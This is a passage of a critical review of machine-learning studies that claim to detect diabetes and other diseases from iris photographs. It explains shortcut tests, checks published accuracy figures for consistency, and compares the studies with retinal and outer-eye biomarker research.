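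*Assessment of iris recognition reliability for eyes affected by ocular pathologies* (2018) describes a collection of 2,996 pictures made to study how eye diseases affect iris recognition. The researchers photographed every eye in infrared, but took colour photographs only when they could see significant changes. A program trained on all these pictures to detect visibly changed eyes could therefore get good results by checking whether a picture is in colour. Later sessions usually followed a treatment such as cataract surgery, so a picture's date also helps indicate whether the eye had been treated.

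The best-known diabetes studies are less exposed to this problem. Bansal's team used one infrared scanner throughout, as did Samant and Agarwal, which leaves less room for differences in lighting or equipment. According to Iuliano and colleagues, Bansal's team noted that the program misclassified operated eyes, so surgery did not help it in that study. Surgery could still act as a shortcut in a dataset where many of the patients have had it.

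Eye diseases also change the images a program analyzes. *Database of iris images acquired in the presence of ocular pathologies* (2018) sorts affected eyes by whether the pupil is no longer round, the iris tissue has changed, or something covers the iris. Any of these can make it harder for the program to find the iris, so it may crop the wrong part of the image. If this happens more often in patients than in controls, the program can use the cropping errors to identify patients.

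### Five tests for shortcuts

Researchers can check for shortcuts with five tests, starting with the cheapest. The first needs only a list of the participants.

One way to check for these differences is to predict the diagnosis without the picture, by training a simple formula on age and sex with the same split of people as the iris program. If the formula does about as well as the program, the study has not shown that the iris adds anything. If the formula's AUC is near 0.5, age and sex do not explain the program's accuracy. The formula can also include the camera, the clinic and the date of the photograph. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* reports a similar check, in which predicting heart attacks from the recording machine's location, software version and cart number gave an AUC of 0.495, no better than chance. The check covers only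 recorded variables, so it would miss an unrecorded difference in lighting.

One check is to cover the iris and pupil with a plain box, then train and test the program on the remaining skin, lashes, eyelids and edge of the photograph. The AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays high, something outside the iris distinguishes patients from controls.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used a set of 93,203 chest X-rays to test whether a neural network could detect disease with the lungs hidden. With a box over the lungs, the network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a formula based on birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray. A trainee radiologist who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. The researchers also tested photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the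 optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box over it, which also hid its outline. Both scores are near 0.5, the level of chance, as expected from a network that uses the disc to detect glaucoma.

The box that hides the iris should be the same size in every picture, because the outline of a tightly fitted box can also carry information. It should hide the pupil too, since diabetes can affect the pupil directly. For a program that receives only a cropped zone of the iris, researchers can instead replace that zone with its average brightness. If the program still does well, the lighting or the general colour of the eye is probably responsible. If it does badly, a camera difference could still explain its original accuracy, because the camera also affects the texture of the iris.

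One way to test the chart is to train the same program on another piece of the iris of the same size. In the right eye, Samant's pancreas zone lies between 7 and 8 o'clock. The mirror-image zone between 4 and 5 o'clock is a good choice because it is equally far from the upper eyelid, which often covers the top of the iris. If both zones give about 90%, the chart has nothing to do with the result. The cause might be a change throughout the iris or a shortcut, and the other tests are needed to tell which. If the pancreas zone does clearly better, that would be the first real evidence for the chart, and the study would be worth repeating with other zones and new people. With 338 people and accuracies around 90%, a gap of more than about five percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. The three best-known diabetes studies used only the pancreas zone.

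Researchers can check whether a program relies on such differences by testing it on patients and controls matched for age, sex, eye colour, clinic and past eye surgery. If its accuracy falls sharply, as it did with the COVID-19 recordings, much of the original accuracy came from the matched features. If its accuracy holds, those features don't explain it, but unmeasured ones still could.

Matching patients and controls after recruitment can exclude much of the sample. In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, a study of an inborn heart defect, matching by age and sex reduced 148 people to 84. The matched groups still differed in scan settings, with 8 of the 42 controls but only 2 of the 42 patients scanned at a higher X-ray voltage. Small samples also make accuracy estimates less precise. With 28 matched pairs, the data in the Parkinson's study were consistent with any AUC from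 0.63 to 0.88.

One way to check for this problem is to test the finished program on patients and controls from a clinic that played no part in its development, recording both groups with the same camera, but not the one used at the first site. If the accuracy collapses, the program relied on something particular to the first site. Shukla and colleagues found that even a change in processing was enough to lower performance. When they gave the Parkinson's network older versions of the sound files, which came from many of the same people but had gone through different software, its AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.618.

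A program can pass a test on data from a second site and still use a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts exist at every site. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals as well as from the original ones, and this shortcut would work wherever the same sex has the disease more often. Diabetic people will also be older than volunteers at most clinics, so the earlier tests are still necessary. If the second site enrols everyone who comes in for a diabetes test, instead of choosing known patients and healthy volunteers, the result will be largely free of the spectrum effect too.

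### Heat maps as evidence

Developers often respond to doubts about shortcuts with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the program's answer. They argue that if the colour falls on the diseased organ, the program must be using signs of the disease.

A program may use the wrong feature even when it uses the right part of the image. In the glaucoma pictures, the heat maps of Sourget and colleagues highlighted the optic disc, as they should. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one group of pictures, a network trained on the disc alone reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. It was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. An iris program that receives only the pancreas zone is an extreme case, because its heat map cannot highlight anywhere else.

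Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, such as faint noise or a colour tint that a camera can add. Sourget and colleagues point out that a heat map of a single image may not reveal such a cue.

Heat maps can also make invalid predictions look convincing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. The network was moderately accurate and came with heat maps, although nothing in a knee shows what a person eats. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that Bassi and Attux concluded their dataset was biased, even though the heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important.

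Heat maps are more useful for finding a shortcut than for ruling one out. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the letters on the X-rays, so they swapped the letters and measured the effect. Janizek advises examining many pictures, because a program can seem to behave well on a few.

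## Checking the reported numbers

An abstract usually gives a few percentages and the number of people studied. A reader can check with a calculator whether these numbers are consistent, without the data or the code. The checks don't show why a number is wrong, and a paper can pass all of them and still have data leakage or badly chosen controls.

### Recovering the number of test cases

The number of correct answers must be a whole number, so some accuracies are impossible for a given number of people. With 27 people, 23 correct answers give 85.2% and 24 give 88.9%. An accuracy of 85.6% for 27 people therefore cannot come from one verdict per person. It could come from several photographs of each person or an average over repeated tests.

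The same reasoning can help estimate the size of an unreported test set. Madhusudhana Rao and colleagues, whose abstract Maujean and colleagues reprint, collected data on 100 patients and reported an accuracy of 0.9166. No whole number out of 100 gives that figure, but 11 out of 12, 22 out of 24 and 33 out of 36 all do if the researchers cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. The 100 patients were therefore probably the whole dataset, with a much smaller test set.

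Researchers sometimes cut off digits instead of rounding, so a reader checking a percentage should allow for a difference of one in the last digit. *Application of Liver Disease Detection Using Iridology with Back-Propagation Neural Network*, by Herlambang, Isnanto and Ajulian Z., gives its best result as 91.42%, although 32 out of 35 rounds to 91.43%.

Different counts can also produce the same percentage. Yohannes's 21 correct answers out of 22 give 95.45%, but so would 105 out of all 110 pictures in the dataset. A reader therefore needs to know the size of the test set.

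The healthcare kiosk program was apparently right on 26 and 25 of 31 test images, and its developers had also used 31 images to calculate the cut-off. They probably tested the program on the same images, though they may have had two sets of 31. Reusing the images would inflate the accuracy only a little, because a program with a single cut-off cannot memorise 31 images, but the figures would not show how accurate the program is on new images.

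The check can settle an inconsistency within a review. Maujean and colleagues give the size of Muzamil's kidney study as 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls in two tables, but as 100 and 100 in a third. The accuracy was 96.8%, which is 1,936 people out of 2,000 but would be 193.6 out of 200, so the larger size is correct.

### Confidence intervals

A program that got 21 of 22 pictures right might have been lucky. The 95% confidence interval shows by how much. The lower limit is the true accuracy at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 21 out of 22, it is the value of p that solves

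p²² + 22 · p²¹ · (1 − p) = 0.025

The first term is the chance of getting all 22 right, and the second is the chance of getting exactly 21 right. The solution is p = 0.772. The upper limit is 99.9%, the true accuracy at which the program would get 21 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. Yohannes's program may therefore be right anywhere from 77% to 99.9% of the time on similar pictures.

Damodaran and colleagues had the same count, because their program correctly classified 21 of 22 healthy people. Yet they report a confidence interval of 86.8% to 100%. Their lower limit matches a common approximation:

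p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 21/22 and n = 22, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of 86.8% to 104.2%. The researchers evidently replaced the impossible upper limit with 100%. The approximation works well for hundreds of cases but badly for 22 cases with a result near 100%. Here it puts the lower limit almost ten percentage points too high.

The table shows the first method applied to other iris programs. In the smallest study, by Banzi and colleagues, the program correctly identified 8 of 10 people in a test for diabetes.

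| Study | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzi and colleagues, diabetes | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| Yohannes, heart disease | 21 of 22 | 95% | 77–99.9% |
| Kiosk program, diabetes | 26 of 31 | 84% | 66–95% |
| Herlambang and colleagues, liver | 32 of 35 | 91% | 77–98% |
| Bansal and colleagues, diabetes | 70 of 80 | 88% | 78–94% |
| Samant and Agarwal, diabetes | About 303 of 338 | 90% | 86–93% |
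| Muzamil and colleagues, kidney disease | 1,936 of 2,000 | 97% | 96–98% |

Only Banzi's result is compatible with guessing, so luck in the choice of test cases cannot fully explain the accuracy of the others.

Intervals also show whether one program is better than another. Ahuja improved on Bansal's accuracy of 87.5%, apparently by classifying 55 of 59 images correctly. The interval for that result runs from 84% to 98%, which includes Bansal's accuracy, so the new method may be no better than the old one.

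A narrow confidence interval means only that chance had little effect on the result. If patients and controls came from different hospitals, Muzamil's program could have learned to recognise the hospital. In that case, the result from 2,000 people would be a precise estimate of how well it recognises hospitals.

### Do the numbers agree with each other?

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

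accuracy = w · sensitivity + (1 − w) · specificity

where w is the share of the people tested who have the disease. It must therefore lie between the other two, and with equal groups it must lie exactly halfway.

Accuracy must fall between sensitivity and specificity, but it doesn't in the figures listed for one of Samant and Agarwal's 2018 papers. Iuliano et al. and Maujean et al. both list an accuracy of 89.61%, a sensitivity of 92.36% and a specificity of 90.59% for 100 diabetic and 100 non-diabetic people. Because the two groups are the same size, the accuracy should be the average of the other two figures, about 91.5%. The difference amounts to about four people out of 200.

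The next table repeats the calculation for other studies:

| Study | People with and without the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported accuracy | Accuracy implied by the other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samant and Agarwal, 2018 | 100 and 100 | 92.36% | 90.59% | 89.61% | 91.5% |
| Samant and Agarwal, 2018 | 180 and 158 | 98.80% | 96.87% | 89.63% | 97.9% |
| Samant and Agarwal, 2019 | 250 and 84 | 86.99% | 93.98% | 95.81% | 88.7% |
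| Padmasini and colleagues, diabetes | 45 and 30 | 97.78% | 100% | 98.67% | 98.7% |
| Muzamil and colleagues | 1,000 and 1,000 | 98.2% | 95.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The accuracy reported in the 2019 study is too high to match the reported sensitivity. It equals 320 correct answers out of 334, or 14 errors, but a sensitivity of 86.99% means that the program missed about 33 of the 250 diabetic people.

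The inconsistencies may have innocent explanations. In the thesis summary, Samant gives 89.63% as the best accuracy and describes 98.8% and 96.87% as the "maximum" sensitivity and specificity. If the maximum values came from different runs or settings, each could be correct, but they would not describe one program. For the 2019 study, the thesis describes the figures as averages, and the researchers also sorted diabetic people by how long they had had the disease, so the accuracy and sensitivity may come from different calculations. A copying error is also possible.

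The 89.61% for 200 people raises a smaller question. Each person should count for half a percentage point, so the result should be 89.5% or 90%, not something in between. Samant and Agarwal had reported 89.66% for 200 people a year earlier, which has the same problem. Averaging over ten equal rounds of cross-validation would not explain either figure, since ten groups of 20 still give multiples of half a point. Unequal groups could explain them, and so could repeating the whole cross-validation several times.

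None of this is evidence of misconduct, but it affected a government review. Maujean and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 97.9% from the sensitivity and specificity of the 338-person study, whose researchers had reported 89.63%. They listed 97.9% as the highest accuracy for diabetes and wrote that the programs would be correct for around 96 to 99 out of 100 people. Anyone who recalculates a study's accuracy should compare the result with the published figure before using it.

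Padmasini's figures are consistent, with a sensitivity of 44 of 45, a specificity of 30 of 30, and an accuracy of 74 of 75. The Australian reviewers still excluded the study for a high risk of bias, partly because of how the researchers interpreted the iris images.

Inconclusive results need a separate check. Hussein's kidney program gave no definite answer for 10 of 116 people. It was right for 102 of the other 106, or 96%, but for only 88% of everyone tested. A clinic would still have to do something about the ten people without a definite answer. Hussein's team properly counted inconclusive answers as failures in its reported figures of 82% for patients and 93% for healthy people.

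When researchers print their raw data, a reader can also recalculate their results. *Pengembangan Sistem Pendeteksi Kelainan Hati Menggunakan Iridologi dengan Metode Jaringan Syaraf Tiruan*, a longer Indonesian account of the liver program by Nusantara P.H, Zahra and Isnanto, lists the texture measurements of all 25 training images. It gives the average contrast as 1.60 for the normal images and 2.17 for the abnormal ones, but the numbers in its table average 1.35 and 2.32. The reported figures are exactly the averages of the first nine images in each group, so someone probably selected too few rows. The mistake made the two groups look more alike than they were, so it did not make the program look better.

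### Reporting the best of several settings

A reader can estimate how much tuning on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. If k settings all have the same true accuracy p, and their results on n images are independent, the best result will average about

p + c · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where c depends on the number of settings. It is 1.03 for 4 settings, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table shows the average best result when every setting is only guessing, with a true accuracy of 50%:

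| Test cases | Best of 4 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 59% | 66% | 71% |
| 100 | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| 338 | 53% | 55% | 57% |

The liver study by Herlambang and colleagues tested four networks on 35 images and reported 91% accuracy. If all four networks were guessing, the best would score about 59% on average, so selection alone cannot explain the 91%. A single guessing network would have about a one in five million chance of getting at least 32 of the 35 images right.

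Selection may still explain why the best network looked better than the others. Together, the four networks were right on 118 of 140 attempts, or 84%. If each had a true accuracy of 84%, the best of the four would score about 91% on average, matching the published result. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect, because networks tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. The accuracies also rose in the same order as the network sizes, which would happen by chance only one time in 24, so size may have helped a little. The fairest estimate of the best network's accuracy is between 84% and 91%.

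According to Nusantara P.H and colleagues, the team first trained eight networks and kept the four with the lowest training error. That choice did not inflate the result because it did not involve the test images. Training error was still a weak basis for choosing, because the largest network had nearly 2,900 adjustable numbers and 25 training images. It could fit those images almost perfectly whether or not it had learned anything useful.

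Something else must explain the high accuracy. The images came from 60 different people, so no one appeared in both sets. But Herlambang and colleagues describe the normal and abnormal livers as "based on Bernard Jensen's iridology chart" and mention no blood test or scan. If someone used the chart to decide which livers were abnormal, the program learned to reproduce the chart's classifications.

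*Heart Disease Detection using Iridology with Principal Component Analysis* (Putra, Isnanto and colleagues, 2018) tried five settings on 40 test images, keeping between 200 and 600 summary measurements from each picture. The accuracies were 67.5%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 92.5%, which means the program got between 27 and 37 images right. That spread is too wide to be luck, so keeping more measurements probably did help. The 92.5% is still likely to be a little high because it was the best of five results on the same images. The researchers would need new images to find out by how much.

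Larger searches leave more room for inflation. If all 90 of Samant's combinations were no better than chance, the best result on 338 people would be about 57%. If they all had a true accuracy of 87%, the best would average up to about 91%. Ahmed and Yaseen may have compared as many as 95 combinations of network and fold number before reporting 83.2%. Their abstract does not give the number of people. With 200 people and a true accuracy of 78%, the best of 95 independent results would average about 85%. Every combination used the same people, so their results could not have been independent, and the real inflation was probably a few points at most.

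### What the accuracy would mean for a patient

Suppose the 200-person study's reported sensitivity of 92.36% and specificity of 90.59% are correct. Half of the people in the study had diabetes, so about 91% of positive results would have been correct. Now suppose a clinic uses the program on 1,000 adults, 100 of whom have diabetes. The program finds 92 of them and gives a false alarm to 85 of the other 900. Of the 177 people who test positive, 92 have diabetes, so the positive predictive value is 52%.

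A screening program would do worse, because it would leave out people who already know they have diabetes. If 30 of the 100 diabetic adults are undiagnosed (close to Samant's figure for India), the program would screen those 30 and the 900 without diabetes. It would find 28 of the 30 and still raise 85 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its positive results would be correct.

Damodaran and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 98.9%. In their test set, 93 of the 115 people had diabetes, or 81%, which no screening clinic would see. The table shows how the same program would do elsewhere:

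| Share of tested people who have diabetes | Positive predictive value, Samant and Agarwal | Positive predictive value, Damodaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 52% | 70% |
| 3.2% | 25% | 41% |

The 70% positive predictive value also depends on a specificity measured in 22 people. If the true specificity is 77%, the lower limit of its confidence interval, the positive predictive value at 10% prevalence falls to 31%.

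Diabetic people made up 61% of the training set but 81% of the test set. A random split would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. The researchers may have divided people by date, or discarded unusable photographs after the split. The abstract also lists groups of 170 and 93 diabetic people, which add up to 263, but gives the total as 264, probably because of a typing error.

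A test with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. A clinic could follow every positive result with a blood test, and at 10% prevalence about 99% of the negative results in the 200-person example would be correct. But accuracy would be a poor reason to buy the program. At that prevalence, the program would be right for 90.8% of people, and calling everyone healthy would be right for 90%.

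### Small studies and missing results

Luck has more effect in small studies, and selective publication makes this worse. Suppose many teams test a useless method and publish only when the result is significantly better than guessing. With 20 people, a team needs at least 15 correct answers, or 75%. With 35 people it needs 24, or 69%, and with 338 people it needs 188, or 56%. Every published study would then report success, and the reported accuracy would fall towards 50% as the studies grew larger.

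The Australian reviewers list results from 12 studies in which a computer analysed the iris, and in 11 of them the researchers reported that the program could detect the disease. The exception is Buchanan's 1996 study. Some of the studies that reported success had very few participants. Even a method that worked would sometimes fail by chance in groups that small, so failures are probably missing from the record. Maujean and colleagues lowered their rating of the evidence on diabetes for this reason, describing it as "a number of small studies all with a positive bias".

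The accuracies do not fall as the studies grow, however. They were 80% with 10 people, 91% with 35 images, 88% with 80 people and 90% with 338. The two largest studies, on 879 and 2,000 people, reported 98% and 97%. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different diseases and used different methods. But if luck and selective publication were the main causes of the high figures, the largest studies should have come closest to 50%. Leakage and differences between patients and controls do not shrink as a study grows, and neither would a real sign of disease in the iris.

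## Real signs of disease in pictures of the eye

Diseases elsewhere in the body can change the eye, and doctors rely on some of those changes. Since 2018, ordinary clinics have used programs that read photographs of the retina to screen diabetic patients. Researchers have also reported signs of anaemia, kidney disease and liver disease in photographs of the front of the eye. People who build iris classifiers can fairly cite this work in their defence.

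### Signs that doctors already use

Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, can leave brownish rings of copper at the edge of the cornea, the clear layer in front of the iris. According to *Ocular Clues to Liver Disease*, a 2026 review, these Kayser-Fleischer rings are the most useful eye sign in liver medicine. The genetic disorder neurofibromatosis type 1 produces small pigmented bumps on the iris, and high blood fats can produce a pale ring in the cornea. Iuliano and colleagues point out that in each case a known substance or type of cell reaches the eye by a known route.

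Diabetes can cause leaking or newly grown blood vessels in the iris, usually alongside damage to the retina. Eye doctors find these vessels by injecting a fluorescent dye and photographing the iris as the dye passes through. They see the leak directly instead of inferring disease from a position on a chart. An ordinary photograph probably shows much less of this damage, but a program might detect some of it.

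Diabetes can also affect pupil size, which could influence even a program that receives only a piece of the iris. A wide pupil squeezes the iris into a narrow ring. When software unrolls that ring into a rectangle of fixed size, it has fewer original pixels to fill the same number of rows, so the texture comes out smoother. Texture measurements from any zone could then contain a little information about diabetes, whether or not the chart is valid.

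Most eye signs are poor tests on their own. Yellowing of the white of the eye shows jaundice but not which illness caused it. *Insights into the liver-eyes connections, from epidemiological, mechanical studies to clinical translation* concludes that the visible signs of liver disease are too nonspecific, and miss too many patients, to establish a diagnosis.

### Liver disease

In 2021 Xiao and colleagues published a study from Guangzhou, China, that tested whether a neural network could do better. They recruited adults at three hospital departments that treat liver disease and at two health examination centres. They photographed the retina and, through a slit lamp (a microscope with a narrow beam of light), the front of the eye. For each kind of picture they trained one network to detect any disease of the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts, and six more to identify particular diseases. The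 training data came from 1,252 people and the test data from 537 others, recruited later and at different sites.

| What the network had to detect | AUC, front of the eye | AUC, retina |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the diseases | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Liver cancer | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Four other types of disease | 0.58–0.69 | 0.62–0.70 |

*Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging* suggests that jaundice may explain why the front of the eye gave better results for cancer and cirrhosis. But Xiao and colleagues also found that the colour and structure of the iris contributed to the predictions, and nobody has explained why. This is some of the better evidence that an illness elsewhere in the body can affect how the iris looks.

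The test sites were not fully independent of the training sites. One was another department of a hospital that had supplied training patients, and the other belonged to the same chain of examination centres. If most of the healthy people came from the examination centres, a network could partly have learned to tell a hospital from an examination centre, and that difference would also have been present in the test data. However, a strong shortcut like this would have pushed the AUC for "any disease" well above 0.74, so it can explain only part of the result.

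Follow-up work has been slow to produce a usable test. Sun Yat-sen University, whose hospital took part in the 2021 study, has registered a study on detecting jaundice from slit-lamp and phone photographs, according to MedPath's *Detection of Jaundice From Ocular Images Via Deep Learning*. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists a newer study of liver disease with 775 participants at one site. According to *Oculomics in Gastrointestinal Disorders*, a 2026 review, most of the research on liver and bowel disease explores associations rather than validating tests.

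### Blood sugar, kidneys and anaemia

*Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs* (Babenko, Mitani and colleagues, 2020), a study by Google researchers, used photographs of the front of the eye, including the eyelids and the white. American clinics had taken them with retinal cameras while screening diabetic patients for eye damage. Using data from 145,832 patients in California, the researchers developed a program to predict whether a patient's HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months, was above 9%, which counts as poor control. They compared the program's predictions with those of a simple formula that used facts a patient could supply on a form.

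| Patients tested | AUC of the program | AUC of the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 27,415 in 18 other states, pupils not dilated | 0.702 | 0.648 |
| 5,058 in 14 other states, pupils dilated | 0.734 | 0.662 |
| 10,402 military veterans near Atlanta | 0.698 | 0.653 |

The formula used age, sex, ethnicity and years with diabetes in the first two groups, and only age and sex in the third. The program scored 4 to 7 points higher than the formula every time. *Detection of signs of disease in external photographs of the eyes* (Mitani, Traynis and colleagues, 2022) is the final version of the study, with a fourth test group and 48,644 test patients in total.

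The program also did slightly better at higher HbA1c cut-offs, as would be expected if it were responding to glucose damage. Its AUC was 0.67 for values above 7% and 0.70 for values above 9%, while the formula stayed at 0.65. Pupil size did not explain the result, because adding it to the formula raised the AUC by only about 0.01 in most comparisons. In this study, the largest of blood sugar and the front of the eye, heat maps for HbA1c highlighted almost only the white of the eye on either side of the iris, where blood vessels are easiest to see.

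Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, then tried nine blood and urine measures, which they fixed before testing. In Los Angeles clinics that had played no part in training, the program beat the simple formula on eight of the nine. The advantage often disappeared among veterans near Atlanta, who were older and 95% male:

| Abnormal result | Los Angeles: program and formula | Atlanta: program and formula |
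|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin (anaemia) | 0.82 and 0.63 | 0.74 and 0.67 |
| High albumin in the urine | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.66 and 0.53 |
| Reduced kidney filtration | 0.81 and 0.72 | 0.74 and 0.74 |
| Low white blood cells | 0.73 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| Low platelets | 0.71 and 0.64 | 0.59 and 0.66 |

Google's *Detecting novel systemic biomarkers* (2023) compares predictions from eye pictures with a formula based on age, sex and ethnicity, to check that the pictures add something to a simple questionnaire. The pictures had a respectable-looking AUC of 0.74 for reduced kidney filtration, but the formula had the same AUC.

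Babenko and colleagues also trained programs on photographs with everything but the iris blacked out. These did worse than programs trained on whole photographs, but they still beat the simple formula for most of the measures, including anaemia. This is the strongest published evidence for a signal in the region that iridologists read, but it has three weaknesses. The outline of the black mask shows the size of the pupil, as the researchers acknowledge. The cornea lies in front of the iris, so any sign in the cornea would also appear in these pictures. And the researchers ran this test only on the Los Angeles photographs. Colour was important for detecting anaemia, and the program beat the formula even when the researchers shrank each picture to 5 by 5 pixels, which leaves hardly more than its overall tint. The photographs from Atlanta had a yellower tint, and the program did less well with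 tiny versions of them.

To find out what such programs had learned, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 2023) built an image generator that could change one feature of a photograph at a time, and recorded how each change affected the prediction. Paler blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the predicted chance of anaemia, as doctors would expect. Thicker eyeliner also raised it. Anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, and the program had apparently learned that people who wear eyeliner are often women.

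A paler eyelid edge raised the predicted chance of poor blood sugar control, possibly because diabetes affects the oil glands there. A thicker pale ring in the cornea lowered it, which was odd because both the ring and high HbA1c become more common with age. The researchers' best guess was that the clinics had referred their sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained in the program were unusually healthy. If so, the link between a thicker ring and better control reflected how patients were referred in Los Angeles.

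More recent work on anaemia has returned to the inner eyelid, where doctors already look for signs of it. *Development of a Deep Learning Model to Estimate Anemia from Palpebral Conjunctiva* (2026) used pictures taken with a portable slit lamp.

### Screening the retina

Programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, are the most advanced. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, the first system in any medical specialty that could give a result without a doctor looking at the picture. In its trial of 900 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

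Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of a newer system. They recruited people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took one picture of each eye, and the software produced a result. Professionals then took a fuller set of pictures and scans, which three certified readers graded without knowing the software's result. Sensitivity was 92% to 93% and specificity 89% to 94%.

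In the first trial, 12.3% of people had the disease, and 60% of the positive results were correct. The researchers therefore measured how often a positive result was correct at a realistic disease frequency, so readers don't have to calculate it. The estimates are less precise than one would expect from "over 1,200 patients" in the title. One trial used a different camera to retest 317 people from another, so there were fewer than 900 different people, and the 93% in the first trial matches 53 of 57 cases. AEYE Health, which makes the system, took part in the research.

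*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen, 2025) independently compared eight commercial systems in the English screening service. It found high sensitivity for the more serious stages, with similar results across population groups. The test used 1.2 million images, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). The researchers invited 25 companies, but 17 did not take part, and their systems may be worse. A smaller independent comparison in Tanzania, described in the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, started with 26 systems and ended with four.

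Performance has also remained high after deployment. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 screened by Google's system. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

Chen, Chan and Chan (2026), in *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence*, pooled 22 studies of automatic systems and estimated a sensitivity of 96% for disease that needs referral. They rated the overall risk of bias as low in every study. That seems generous, since three of the studies relied on a single doctor for each reference diagnosis. In one American clinic study, the system could not grade 36.5% of cases. Predicting disease is harder than detecting it. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports that a program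 that forecast who would develop retinopathy within two years had an AUC of 0.79 on its own data and 0.70 on other data.

Retinopathy is damage to the retina, so a photograph of the retina shows the disease itself. These programs learn from people who read pictures, as iridology programs do, but other doctors can check the readings with a scan or a dye. An iridologist who judges the pancreas from the iris is making a claim about a different organ, and only a test of that organ can check it.

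### The argument from unexpected signals

Defenders of iris classifiers can reasonably argue that deep learning may detect signs of disease that people have missed. Programs have predicted a person's sex, smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and Lang and colleagues describe previously unknown retinal differences between the sexes. Researchers had no theoretical reason to look for anaemia in photographs that show mostly iris. If deep learning can find signals that specialists missed for a century, then the lack of a nerve pathway from the pancreas to the iris and the failures of human iridologists are only weak evidence against iris classifiers.

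The argument is right about mechanisms, as Worrall also granted. Some diseases do leave traces in the iris. The iris-only experiment suggests that the iris, or something photographed with it, carries some information about health.

But a method that can find unexpected signs of disease can also find unexpected shortcuts. The same method picked up both pale vessels and eyeliner, so a surprising result needs stricter tests than an expected one. *Diagnosing Systemic Disorders with AI Algorithms Based on Ocular Images* describes a program that distinguished malignant from benign lung nodules using pictures of the white of the eye, with an AUC of 0.897. The program may have found a real sign of cancer, but the review also notes bias in how patients were selected, and the AUC alone cannot rule out a shortcut.

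Google's team reached an AUC of 0.70 using more than 100,000 patients and images of the whole front of the eye. That corresponds to about 64% accuracy when the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width. Iris-chart studies report 90% accuracy using a few hundred people and a small piece of the iris, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965 under the same assumptions. Google's task was harder, because all its patients had diabetes and many were close to the cut-off. Even so, the gap is large enough to make leakage or recruitment differences a likelier explanation than a better signal.

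Even a real signal somewhere in the iris would not show that the pancreas zone reflects the pancreas. For example, someone could train a program on the liver zone cropped from photographs of patients with complete Kayser-Fleischer rings, and it could detect Wilson disease, which affects the liver, with high accuracy. But the copper ring would cross the outer edge of the kidney, heart and lung zones as well as the liver zone.

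### How the studies compare

| | Who decided the correct answer | Who took part | Tests at new sites | Comparison with simple facts about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outer-eye studies | Laboratory results in medical records | Patients at eye screening, nearly all diabetic | Yes, and several results failed | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Clinical diagnosis | People at hospital departments and examination centres | Partly independent | Not in the abstract |
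| AEYE Health's retinopathy trials | Three masked readers with extra scans | Diabetic people at routine screening | Yes | None, since the damage is visible |
| Best-known iris-chart studies of diabetes | Usually a blood glucose test | Known patients and healthy people, separately | None | None that shows what the iris added |

The iris-chart studies have some advantages over Google's. They compared diabetic with non-diabetic people. Google's first study could not do this, so it did not test whether the method can find new cases of diabetes. Samant measured glucose directly, whereas Google's HbA1c values came from medical records and sometimes from a different visit. Google's formula left out weight and medication in the main analyses, and most of the Google researchers own shares in its parent company.

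The iris-chart studies make the strongest claims with the weakest tests. *Comparative Study of Iris and Retinal Images* (2020) compared 45 diabetic people with 30 others and concluded that the iris reveals diabetes before the retina does. But the iris would also appear to reveal diabetes earlier if the groups differed in some other way that showed in the iris pictures. One study of 75 people is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

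### An experiment that could separate the explanations

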